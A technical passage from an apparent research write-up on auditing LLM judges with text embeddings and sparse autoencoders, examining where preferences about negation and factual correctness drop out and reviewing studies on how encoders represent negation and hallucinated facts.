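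A reconstruction may fail because of the decoder rather than the embedding. Seputis and Langerak reconstructed 32-token texts with a decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, because the decoder for short texts was unavailable. They recovered 4.8% of the texts exactly, compared with 60.9% in the original study. Both studies used the same encoder, so the lower figure is not evidence that its embeddings contained less information.

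The length of the vector doesn't explain the loss either. Even at one byte per number, the 1,536 numbers in a text-embedding-3-small vector take up as much storage as 1,536 characters of plain text, or about 250 words. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes how to adjust a single vector until an unchanged language model, given that vector, reproduces a chosen text word for word. Each vector is made for one text, so the result doesn't show that an encoder stores this much, but it suggests that if embeddings of long texts lose detail, the encoder's training is a more likely reason than the vector's length.

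### Five places of loss

Since a property can survive in the embedding and still be missing from the audit's results, an auditor needs to know where it dropped out. Each of the five possible places has its own check:

| Where the preference drops out | Check |
|---|---|
| Its cause is not in the response text | The judge's verdict changes when the responses stay the same |
| The embedding lacks the property | Linear and non-linear classifiers both stay near an AUC of 0.5 on new contrast pairs |
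| Only a non-linear classifier can read the property | A non-linear classifier succeeds on the embeddings where a linear one fails |
| The property is too small for the SAE | A linear probe succeeds on the embedding differences but fails on the SAE's activations |
| A unit captures the property but has the wrong description | The unit responds to contrast pairs for the property, while its description names something else |

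All of these checks start from a property the auditor already suspects. The auditor should first use contrast pairs to confirm that the property affects the judge's choices.

### Causes outside the response text

Position bias is the simplest case, and an auditor can detect it by swapping the two responses. Asking the judge the same question twice shows how much of its behaviour is random. The judge's preference can also depend on the prompt. "Yes, that is safe" may be a good answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another, but its embedding is the same in both cases. An auditor can test for this by adding the prompt's embedding to the predictors and checking whether the predictions improve.

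A cause outside the text can still show up indirectly in the features. Wedgwood and colleagues found that in about 25% of the cases where gpt-5.1 preferred an OpenAI model's response and humans did not, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active for the OpenAI response. They think this probably explains part of the judge's preference for OpenAI models. To support that, we would also need to know how often the feature is active in other pairs.

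### Properties that the embedding lacks

Absence is the hardest of the five to establish, because it requires every reasonable way of reading the vector to fail. A high cosine between the embeddings of a contrast pair does not show that the encoder fails to encode the difference, because the large part that two vectors share can hide a small, consistent difference. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly.

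Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether cosine similarity between sentence embeddings predicts what information classifiers can extract from them. Using four language models from the BERT family, they represented each sentence in three ways: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of a random token. They then trained linear classifiers on 216 language tasks.

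The cosine between two vectors was a poor guide to how similarly they performed. With Electra, the average vector and the special-token vector had a cosine close to zero, but they scored 0.977 and 0.937 on a task about whether a pronoun agrees in number with the noun it refers to. With RoBERTa, the two vectors were very close together but scored 0.825 and 0.345.

In a second experiment, Nastase and Merlo tested whether the two kinds of vector encode information in the same way. They built 4,004 sentences from 14 patterns of noun, verb and prepositional phrases. They then trained a network to compress a sentence's vector and pick, from eight candidates, the one with the same pattern. A network trained on Electra's averaged vectors scored 0.999 out of 1 on the special-token vectors, which it had not seen in training. The information was in weighted combinations of many numbers, which the cosine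 does not measure. DeBERTa's two vectors were also almost at right angles, but the network failed on both.

This study used raw language models rather than encoders trained to produce similar vectors for related texts, and it compared different vectors for the same sentence rather than contrast pairs. It therefore doesn't show whether text-embedding-3-small encodes negation or correctness, but it does show that a cosine alone isn't enough to determine this. Cao's work on negation supports this point, since reweighting the numbers in existing embeddings helped distinguish a sentence from its negation.

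A convincing check trains both kinds of classifier on many contrast pairs and tests them on new ones. As a control, the same classifiers should detect another property in the same embeddings with the same number of examples. If they can't, their failure on the original property may be due to too little data.

### Properties that only a non-linear classifier can read

A linear classifier computes a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so it can't represent a preference that depends on a combination of properties. For example, a judge might like formal answers to legal questions and informal answers to personal ones. If formal and legal are coded as +1, and informal and personal as −1, the judge prefers responses where the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate those responses from the rest. An SAE unit also computes a weighted sum before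 the sparsity step, so it has the same limitation.

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's can cause a similar loss. For example, a judge might prefer moderate formality, with an ideal of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. If response A scores 5 and response B scores 3, the judge picks A. If A scores 7 and B scores 5, it picks B. The difference is +2 both times, so no classifier given only this difference can predict both choices, although the separate embeddings could contain enough information to do so.

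Such effects may partly explain a large gap in predictive performance that Wedgwood and colleagues found. Their SAE features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the judge, while features from a neural network trained on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84. They conclude that the relation between embedding differences and judgments is significantly non-linear.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of non-linearity, because the network also received the prompt's embedding and learned from the verdicts, while the SAE did neither. The network also scored each response separately, so it could learn a preference for a moderate amount of something. A fairer test would train a linear and a non-linear classifier on the same embeddings and verdicts. The gap still shows that the embeddings of the prompt and responses contain much more information about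 the judges' choices than the 32 SAE features do, even for the subjective questions in this audit.

### Properties too small for the SAE

An SAE learns to reduce squared error, so pairs with larger differences influence what it learns more. For embeddings of length one, the squared length of the difference is 2(1 − cos). A pair with a cosine of 0.5 therefore contributes 1.0 to the quantity the SAE must reconstruct, while a pair with a cosine of 0.91 (a figure from the factual-correctness tests described later) contributes only 0.18. The wrong birth date and town in the painter example, at a cosine of about 0.99, would contribute about 0.02.

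Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses. In 950 pairs, the two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In the other 50, they differ only in one fact and have a cosine similarity of 0.91. The ordinary pairs contribute 950 to the total squared distance and the factual pairs contribute 9, so reconstructing all the factual pairs perfectly would remove less than 1% of the total. A unit that reduced the error on the ordinary pairs by 1% would remove 9.5, so training would favour that unit, even if the judge decided all 50 factual pairs by the fact alone.

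Even the figure of 9 is correct only if the factual differences all point in the same direction. An SAE unit represents one direction, so it is useful only if many pairs share that direction. Refusal pairs probably do, since refusals tend to use similar phrases. Factual-error pairs may not, because correcting a date changes different words from correcting a dose or the name of a city. If the 50 differences were all at right angles, the best single unit could remove only 0.18 from the total, the same as reconstructing one pair.

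The sparsity step can remove a small property even after the SAE has learned a unit for it. If the unit's direction has length one, a difference with a squared length of 0.18 gives an activation of at most about 0.42. If the smallest activation the SAE keeps in a batch is 0.45, the SAE sets this one to zero.

Evidence from language models suggests that SAE features can make a property harder to read. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the evaluation that Peng and colleagues discuss, which covers 113 classification tasks. For each task, they trained classifiers on a language model's activations and on selected features from SAEs with 16,000 to a million units, then used validation data to pick the best classifier. The SAE classifiers won in only 14 tasks, and including them among the options slightly lowered the average result. They also brought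 no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.

Kantamneni and colleagues used activations, not text embeddings, so the size of the effect may differ in an audit. But an audit's SAE has only 32 units, which leaves less room for minor properties. To check for this loss, the auditor can compare a probe trained on the embedding differences with one trained on the SAE's activations for the same pairs. A third probe, trained on the reconstruction error (the part of each difference that the SAE failed to rebuild), can confirm that the property is in that error.

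### Units with the wrong description

Even when a unit captures the property, the auditor may not be able to identify the property from that unit. In the judge audit, 14 of the 32 unit descriptions failed the fidelity test. The AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 came from all 32 units, so some of the predictive information may lie in the units whose descriptions failed.

A description that passes the fidelity test can also be incomplete. For example, a unit might respond both to refusals and to answers that correct a false assumption in the question. If the five example pairs all contain refusals, the description will cover only refusals, and the auditor will attribute the judge's preference for corrections to a preference for refusals. Wedgwood and colleagues drew their test pairs from those with large activations, so a pass is little evidence that the description fits pairs where the unit is only weakly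 active.

Contrast pairs can reveal the mistake. The auditor edits a response so that it corrects a false assumption without refusing, embeds both versions, and checks whether the unit's activation changes. The auditor can get ideas for what to test by reading the pairs where the description and the activation disagree.

### Which claim of absence holds

A preference missing from the audit does not necessarily mean that the embedding failed to encode the relevant property. Embeddings of many short texts preserve enough information for a decoder to recover every word, including any negation or date. For responses of several hundred words, it remains unproven that the embedding omits the property, because poor reconstructions can come from the decoder as well as the embedding.

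A small SAE may lack a unit for a property because the property changed the embedding too little, or in too many different directions. This explanation is better supported than the claim that the embedding lost the information, and an auditor can test it with probes. Until someone does, a missing feature is weak evidence that the property doesn't affect the judge's decisions.

An embedding may preserve a factual claim without encoding whether it is true. Someone who reconstructs the statement that a painter was born in 1954 still has to know the painter's real date of birth to tell whether the statement is correct. Reconstruction can therefore show that the embedding preserves a claim, but only tests on true and false statements can show whether it also distinguishes true claims from false ones.

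## Testing for negation

Negation is easier to test than factual correctness because a simple program can negate a sentence without anyone knowing whether it is true. The usual test compares a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with a copy that has "not" added. If cosine similarity tracked meaning, the sentence would be closer to the paraphrase than to the negated copy.

### A sentence, its paraphrase and its negation

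Cao gives an example from the STS Benchmark, where people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. With the encoder gte-base, the first sentence had a cosine of 0.82 with the paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. Eight of the nine encoders Cao tested placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both a cosine of 0.95.

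Cao then repeated the comparison on the benchmark's training pairs, using a tool that adds or deletes simple verbal negations to make a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. Cao sorted the pairs into five bands by human rating and checked whether the first sentence was closer to its partner or to its negation. In the lowest band (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the encoders, and results were similar in the next two bands. Between 0.6 and 0.8, this fell to 51.57%. In the top band (0.8 to 1), the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases.

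The results in the lower bands are not evidence of a fault, because a sentence about a white horse does have more in common with its negation than with a sentence about interest rates. The top band is the fair test because its partners are true paraphrases. The result there, 77%, is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so cosine similarity does respond to negation, but adding "not" moves the vector about as far as a moderate change of detail does.

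Embeddings also handle reversals without a "not" poorly. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare "Global warming is real" with several other sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for "Global warming is a hoax", slightly higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". The latter contains a "no" but agrees with the original, so an encoder that detected only negative words would also get it wrong.

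### Holding word overlap constant

All these tests confound negation with wording, because negating a sentence usually means adding or swapping one word, whereas paraphrasing it means replacing several. Frias (2026) measured this in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* using Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" share three words out of five, for an overlap of 0.6. In Frias's material, a natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. An encoder that relies heavily on wording will fail such a comparison even if its vectors also contain information about negation.

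Frias therefore wrote four variants of each original text: one that agreed with it in similar words, one that agreed in different words, one that reversed it in similar words, and one that reversed it in different words. There were 80 pairs over two tasks. The AUC is the chance that a pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings. When Frias compared reversals in similar words with agreements in different words, as the usual test does, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and never above 0.04. When word overlap was held constant, the AUC for the same encoders ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, with medians of 0.74 and 0.73 on the two tasks.

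The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, did even better on the most direct comparison, between complete reversals and paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. Their AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. This is the best evidence that some general-purpose text encoders encode negation. But the test used only ten pairs of each kind, one annotator and texts generated by a language model. The confidence interval for the AUC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.

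The results also varied a lot between encoders. A production system was using a shortened version of nomic-embed-text, which scored 0.535 and 0.44, and restoring its full length did not help. We can't infer from either result how text-embedding-3-small, the encoder in the judge audit, would perform.

Tests that hold overlap constant show what the vectors contain, but overlap varies in the texts people write. The production system used its encoder to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same, and it approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, at a cosine of 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were both harder to detect than negation.

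### Larger encoders and language-model backbones

SemAntoNeg is a harder test that combines negation with antonyms. The encoder's vectors have to identify the correct paraphrase among three candidates. For "The shop is open", for instance, the right choice might be "The shop is not closed" and the wrong ones "The shop is not open" and "The shop is closed". Counting negative words doesn't help here, because a negation and an antonym together restore the original meaning. Random choice would be right 33.3% of the time, and Cao reports these results:

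| Encoder | Parameters | Correct on SemAntoNeg |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (older) | 110 million | 31.3% |
| all-roberta-large-v1 (older) | 355 million | 35.3% |
| gte-base | 137 million | 47.1% |
| bge-base | 109 million | 53.7% |
| bge-large | 335 million | 64.7% |
| mxbai-embed-large | 335 million | 65.8% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 560 million | 68.9% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 55.0% |
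| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 7 billion | 58.5% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 81.8% |

The two older encoders averaged 33.3%, no better than chance, while the eight newer general-purpose ones Cao tested averaged 58.6%. The last three rows show encoders built on large language models, which Cao tested on about two thirds of the questions.

Within the bge, e5 and gte families, the larger version did better, and the two gte encoders built on Qwen2 differ by almost 27 percentage points. But size and a language-model backbone aren't enough by themselves to make an encoder handle negation reliably. SFR-Embedding-2_R has about 20 times as many parameters as mxbai-embed-large and did worse. Even on single sentences, the best encoder chose wrongly in almost one case in five. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, though Cao's comparison can't separate their effects.

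Results are worse on NevIR, a retrieval test that uses two passages that are identical except for one negation, and two queries, each of which fits only one of the passages. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so chance is 25%. Truong and colleagues report 8.1% for all-mpnet-base-v2. We would expect a score below chance if the encoder gives the two queries nearly the same vector. The same passage then comes first both times, which is wrong for one of the queries, so the encoder gets no credit for the pair.

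In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) extended the test to newer models, including OpenAI's small and large text encoders and several built on language models with 7 billion parameters. One of these, GritLM, handled negation better than earlier encoders. However, the only systems that did reasonably well on both NevIR and a second test, with queries that exclude something, were cross-encoders, which read the query and passage together, and language models that read all the candidates and rank them. Neither kind of system compresses each text into a vector before the comparison.

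Negation results for text encoders released in 2026 are scarce, and Frias's August 2026 audit used well-established encoders. Some recent evidence comes from encoders that match text with sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested one called WAVE, which has 7 billion parameters, and found that a negated description was slightly closer to its affirmative version than to a paraphrase. WAVE also had trouble distinguishing which sound was negated, and moving the negation from one sound to another left the vectors with a similarity of 0.90. It did worse on several measures than CLAP, the other encoder tested.

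### "Not" as a direction in the vector

The results so far come mostly from similarity scores, and a poor result can mean either that the vector lacks the negation or that the similarity score reflects it poorly. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for CLIP, which uses separate encoders to place images and text in the same vector space. When a user searches for an image by typing a description, CLIP ranks the images by how similar their vectors are to the description's.

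CLIP detected whether an image contained an object with an AUC of 0.88. But it ranked images for "no X" almost the same way as for "a X", with a rank correlation of 0.94, so a search for images without a dog returned images with dogs.

To find out why, Alshehri and colleagues split the text's vector into two parts:

$$t = t_{span} + t_{\perp}$$

The vector for "no dog" can be split into a part along the vector for "a dog" and a part at right angles to it, which contains whatever the "no" added. The similarity score is a dot product, so it is the sum of the two parts' contributions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for absence. "No dog" is (0.95, 0.3), an image with a dog is (0.9, −0.2), and an image without one is (0.3, 0.2). The image with the dog wrongly scores higher, at 0.795 against 0.345. If we multiply the second part of the text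 vector by 5, the image without a dog scores higher, at 0.585 against 0.555.

The real vectors gave similar results. At first, an image without the object outscored one with it only 12% of the time. Increasing the weight of the second part raised this to 66%. Alshehri and colleagues also subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" for many objects. The directions were fairly consistent, with a cosine of 0.62, and ranking images along them placed correct images above incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.70. They conclude that CLIP encodes negation but the similarity score doesn't apply it.

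This holds for a single "not" or "no". For "neither A nor B", the second part of the vector pointed towards images that contain the objects, so giving it more weight couldn't help. Even for a simple negation, 66% is modest when chance is 50%.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a linear classifier is trained to separate captions from their negated copies in CLIP's text vectors and its weights then serve as a negation direction. Such a classifier could succeed by detecting the word "not" without identifying what it applies to. A stricter test would include sentences such as "The shop is not closed", which contains "not" but means that the shop is open.

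### Whether text encoders have the same direction

In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) looked for a shared negation direction in three text encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They generated 1,000 pairs of plain and negated sentences in each of seven languages. For each pair, they rotated the plain sentence's vector to a common reference position and recorded the step from there to the negated sentence. They then used the average step to predict the vector of a new negated sentence from its plain version. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.788 with the true vectors, slightly higher than when they predicted conditional or more polite versions of sentences. Averaging the differences without the rotation worked about as well.

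Cao found that a sentence and its negation have similar embeddings, with cosines between 0.6 and 1. Predicting that negation leaves the vector unchanged might therefore score as well as Freenor and Alvarez's 0.788. Neither of their two baselines was an unchanged vector, so their result is compatible with a consistent direction for negation but doesn't establish one.

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) reports that negation strongly affects particular numbers in the vectors of BERT, an older language model. Thirteen of these numbers scored 0.8 or more on a measure of how closely a number follows a given change, and the highest score was 0.9987. But BERT had no contrastive training on related texts, the step that might weaken negation. This result, Frias's matched pairs and Cao's success at reweighting existing vectors together make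 it likely that many text encoders represent a simple "not" in short sentences. It is less certain whether they represent it as one direction that holds across subjects.

### Negation in embedding differences

If there is such a direction, *n*, then the vector of "not X" is roughly the vector of "X" plus *n*. An embedding-based audit is more likely to detect *n* than a similarity score is. When response A contains the negated version and response B the plain one, subtracting B's vector from A's cancels the shared subject and leaves *n*. This avoids the problem with CLIP's scores, where the subject outweighed the negation.

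The difference is still small. In the polar bear example, where the cosine is 0.94, its squared length is 0.12. Suppose the 50 pairs that differ in one fact in the earlier example differed by a negation instead. Together they would then contribute 6 to the total the SAE has to reconstruct. If any two of their differences have a cosine of 0.62, as in CLIP, a single unit could remove about 62% of that, or 3.7. This is far more than the 0.18 for factual differences at right angles, but less than the 9.5 from a 1% improvement on the 950 ordinary pairs. An SAE with only 32 units would therefore probably have no unit for negation.

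A second problem would remain even with a larger SAE, because the unit would measure which response contains more negation, while a sensible judge cares whether the negation is correct. Such a judge would accept "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" but reject "Do not call an ambulance" as advice after a heart attack. Suppose that in 100 pairs the negated response is right 50 times, and the judge always picks the right one. The judge then chooses the negated response half the time, so the unit's win-rate difference is zero, even though every verdict depended on the negation. The audit could detect only a general preference for or against negative statements.

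To find the judge's actual preference, the auditor would need features that combine the negation with what it negates, such as "advises against calling an ambulance". A linear unit could learn one of these features if it came up often enough, but each would cover only a few pairs.

### One "not" in a long response

Almost all these measurements use single sentences or short instructions, whereas judges compare responses of several hundred words. NevIR comes closest to those conditions because it uses whole passages that differ in one negation, and single-vector encoders did poorly on it. No direct measurement seems to exist for long chatbot responses, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect.

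Suppose a response has 20 sentences and its embedding is the average of their vectors. Negating one sentence moves that sentence's vector by about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12) and the average by a twentieth of that, or 0.017. The squared distance for the whole response is then 0.0003, 400 times smaller than the 0.12 for the sentence alone. Real encoders process the sentences together, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Still, Frias observed cosines of up to 0.9997 between instructions and rewrites that changed their meaning, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.0006.

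Long responses also contain other negations. Van den Elsen and colleagues cite estimates that 9% to 32% of sentences in English texts contain one, so a response of 20 sentences would have about two to six. Reversing one recommendation by adding a "not" changes that count only slightly, and doesn't change it at all if the writer removes a "not" elsewhere. An encoder that records how much negation a text has, but not what each negation applies to, would give "Take ibuprofen, not aspirin" and "Take aspirin, not ibuprofen" very similar vectors. *The Sound of Absence* found this pattern in the audio-text encoders it tested. If text encoders share it, a probe for "contains a negation" could succeed on long responses even when no probe could detect that the advice had been reversed.

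### How judges treat reversed statements

An audit can miss a preference about negation only if judges respond to negation. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built pairs that could show whether they do, by taking long answers from GPT-4-turbo and damaging them in 22 ways. In 91 of the answers they negated a fact, for instance by changing "will have" to "won't have". People checked that each change deserved a lower mark. Five language models then judged the answers one at a time, in pairs, or against a reference answer.

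On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. That average covers all types of error, including spelling mistakes, wrong units and missing content, so it is not a miss rate for negation. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but didn't lower the score. Judges from 2024 were also much weaker than those in the audit. No one seems to have published how often gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 or gemini-3-flash-preview choose the original over a copy with one recommendation reversed.

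Indirect evidence suggests that a capable judge can recognize negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues used language models to rank passages, a task close to a judge's because the models read the candidates in full alongside the query. These models did better on NevIR than every other kind of system, though still worse than people. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a judge marked answers to negated questions and agreed closely with the majority of three human annotators. However, its prompt stated that the questions were negated and asked about one criterion at a time, whereas a judge choosing the better of two long responses gets no hint about negation.

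*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the instruction contained a simple negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the models it studied, negation consistently changed the internal computations, but often not enough to change the answer. A judge might therefore detect a reversal in one pair and miss it in the next.

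The audit did find one preference about the direction of advice, namely that gpt-5.1 disfavoured legal advice that promotes active steps. This is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because a response that recommends calling the police normally gives different reasons and next steps from one that advises against it, and those words change the embedding. The audit is most likely to miss a reversal in the advice when the rest of the response stays the same.

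Suppose a user asks whether to stop a prescribed medicine before an operation, and two responses explain the risks in nearly the same words. One concludes "do not stop it without asking your surgeon", and the other leaves out the "not". One judge always picks the first response, while another ignores the difference and picks whichever is slightly more formal. If such pairs are a small part of the data, both judges could get almost the same list of features and win-rate differences, although only the first consistently rejects the dangerous answer. An auditor could tell the judges apart by reversing one recommendation in real responses and showing each judge the original and edited copy in both orders.

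## Testing for factual correctness

Whether a sentence is correct depends on the world as well as on its wording. If we replace "Charles Darwin" with "Alfred Wallace" in "Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*", the sentence remains as fluent and as relevant to a question about the book's author, but becomes false.

Reconstruction experiments suggest that embeddings of short texts often preserve the names in them. Encoding whether a name is correct is harder. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" are true, while "The capital of France is Madrid" and "The capital of Spain is Paris" are false. Suppose each sentence's vector is the sum of a part for the country and a part for the city. The true vector minus the false one is then Paris − Madrid for France and Madrid − Paris for Spain. These differences are opposites, so no single direction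 leads from false to true for both countries, and any linear probe has an AUC of 0.5 on the four sentences, even if the vectors record every country and city perfectly.

For truth to be readable from the vector, the encoder would have to work out whether the city belongs to the country and, if it does, add a component that marks the statement as true. An encoder built on a large language model may have the knowledge to do this, but contrastive training seldom rewards it. Without such a component, correcting Wallace to Darwin and correcting Madrid to Paris move the vector in unrelated directions, whereas adding "not" may move the vectors of many sentences in a similar direction.

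### Pairs that differ in one fact

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how far one wrong fact moves an embedding. They studied methods that estimate a language model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and checking whether they agree. The check must treat "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as the same answer and "The capital of France is Madrid" as a different one.

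Hoche and colleagues collected language-model answers that contained the reference answer word for word. They had a model replace the correct fact with a plausible wrong one and keep the rest of the sentence. Over 1,000 such pairs, the general-purpose encoder sentence-t5-large gave the correct and incorrect answers a mean cosine of 0.91. A correct full sentence and the bare correct answer, such as "Paris", had a mean cosine of only 0.36. The form of an answer therefore affected the cosine far more than its correctness did.

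Hoche and colleagues also tested the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, using 491 pairs of correct and incorrect answers that ended in the same four words. One pair was "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The last-token vectors within each pair had a mean cosine similarity of 0.87. They attribute this similarity to the model's training to predict the next word, which makes the most recent words count most.

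Neither figure proves that the information is missing, because two embeddings can have a high cosine and still differ in a small, consistent way. Hoche and colleagues made the difference larger by retraining the same encoder, which lowered the mean cosine of the 1,000 pairs to 0.45. The retrained encoder still measures whether answers agree, not whether they are true. It gave a similarity of 0.980 to two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, and 0.975 to two naming Paris.

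A wrong fact changes an embedding even less when the text is longer. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used passages averaging 116 words from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning questions. A language model wrote two versions of each passage: a near-copy with a single alteration, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and a rewrite in a different style that was supposed to keep every fact. In 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, a small off-the-shelf encoder placed the altered copy closer to the original than it placed the rewrite. The mean cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

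This comparison has the same weakness as the usual negation test, because the faithful text also differs most in wording. The rewrites were also about five times as long as the originals. Adeola found that the gap between the two cosines was 0.217 in the quarter of cases where rewriting lengthened the text most and 0.119 in the quarter where it lengthened the text least. Length therefore explains part of the result, and we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if the lengths were equal.

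The cosine of 0.992 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.016, compared with 0.18 for the shorter answers in Hoche and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the encoders differ, but even without the rewrites it suggests that a unit for such a difference would do little to reduce the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on long responses. The earlier calculation for negation suggested the same.

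Even a text with many invented details can have an embedding close to that of an accurate one. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether language models recognise particular people. Responses that showed recognition had a mean cosine of 0.88 with a reference biography, compared with 0.80 for responses that didn't, and the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. A fabricated biography of a computer scientist still resembles an accurate one if it names the right subfield. This test also had a reference text, which a judge audit lacks.

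### Three types of hallucination

Some false answers do stand out in the embedding. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tries to predict which ones by dividing false or unsupported answers into three types according to where their embeddings fall:

- An *unfaithful* answer ignores a document that the user supplied. Its embedding is closer to the question than to the document.
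- A *confabulation* brings in foreign content, such as an invented institution or mechanism. Its embedding lies outside the region of plausible answers to the question.
- A *factual error within the frame* uses the same vocabulary, names and sentence structure as a correct answer. Its embedding lies inside that region.

For unfaithful answers, Marín divides the angle between the response *r* and the question *q* by the angle between the response and the supplied document *c*:

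$$\mathrm{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

If a response is 60° from the question and 40° from the document, the ratio of the two angles is 1.5, which suggests the response drew on the document. A ratio below 1 suggests it stayed closer to the question. On 10,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark with false answers that ChatGPT was prompted to write, this ratio separated faithful from unfaithful answers with an average AUC of 0.805 across five encoders. Plain cosine similarity did better, at 0.941.

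Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, reached a very different conclusion about HaluEval. Embedding-based detectors, including one that used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, wrongly flagged 100% of the sound answers. The two results can be compatible because Sinha's method sets the threshold to catch a guaranteed share of the hallucinations, while an AUC averages over all thresholds. For example, a detector might rank 94% of hallucinations as more suspicious than every sound answer, and the other 6% as less suspicious than all of them. Its AUC would be 0.94, but it would have to flag every sound answer to catch 95% of the hallucinations. This example shows only that both figures are possible, and differences in the encoders and comparisons may explain part of the gap.

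For confabulations, Marín uses the direction from a question to its answer. Let *μ* be the average of these directions over a set of verified answers, scaled to length one. The score of a new answer is

$$\Gamma = \frac{r-q}{\|r-q\|}\cdot\mu$$

A score near 1 means the answer lies in the usual direction from its question. On claims that experts had marked as accurate or inaccurate, this score's AUC was 0.243 higher than that of an entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. On sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, the score's AUC was 0.131 lower than the classifier's. According to Marín, this is because the biographies mix confabulations with small factual errors, and the score can detect only the confabulations.

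### Errors that change the vocabulary

HaluEval's wrong answers may be unusually easy to detect because a model was instructed to write them. Marín therefore built a set of 212 questions in nine fields, including programming, finance and medicine, and had a non-expert answer them from memory. The non-expert's wrong answers averaged 57 words and the correct ones 56, so length could not distinguish them.

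The test was whether the correct answer was closer to the question than the wrong one. With four encoders, this was true for 88% to 97% of a HaluEval sample but for only 69% to 78% of the human errors. It was true for 73% to 76% of the plausible false answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same 212 questions. Claude's errors were also closer to the correct answers, with mean cosines of 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the human errors.

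The results depended on what kind of knowledge the question required. In fields where correct and wrong answers follow the same template, the correct one was closer in 56.9% of cases, not much better than guessing. For example, one wrong answer said that the GROUP BY command in the database language SQL divides work between computers, when it groups rows that share a value, but the answer was phrased like any explanation of a command. For questions about how the world works, the correct answer was closer in 87.8% of cases. One wrong answer said that the gene-editing tool CRISPR corrects the folding of proteins, and it included words such as "chaperones", which a correct answer wouldn't contain.

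An audit could therefore detect some errors, but only through the vocabulary they use. A unit that responded to the CRISPR mistake would probably get a description such as "discusses protein folding", and it would also be active for a correct answer about proteins. All 212 human errors come from one English speaker, and several fields have few questions, so the percentages may not hold for other people or for mistakes chatbots make unprompted.

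### The TruthfulQA test

Marín predicts that no measure based on angles can separate a factual error within the frame from a correct answer. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", "Sydney" and "Canberra" should score equally well. He argues that contrastive training groups texts by how their words are used, which does not depend on whether the texts are true. He calls the prediction a working hypothesis, and nobody has proved it for contrastive encoders in general.

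To test it, he used TruthfulQA, a benchmark from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) with 817 questions in 38 categories. For each question, he compared a truthful answer with a false one that reflects a common misconception:

| Method | AUC for picking out truthful answers |
|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.311 |
| Cosine between question and answer | 0.365 |
| Direction score Γ, tested on answers not used to compute μ | 0.535 |
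| Direction score Γ, with all truthful answers used to compute μ | 0.579 |
| Logistic regression on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The direction score supports the prediction. On answers not used to compute *μ*, its confidence interval ran from 0.473 to 0.600, which includes chance level.

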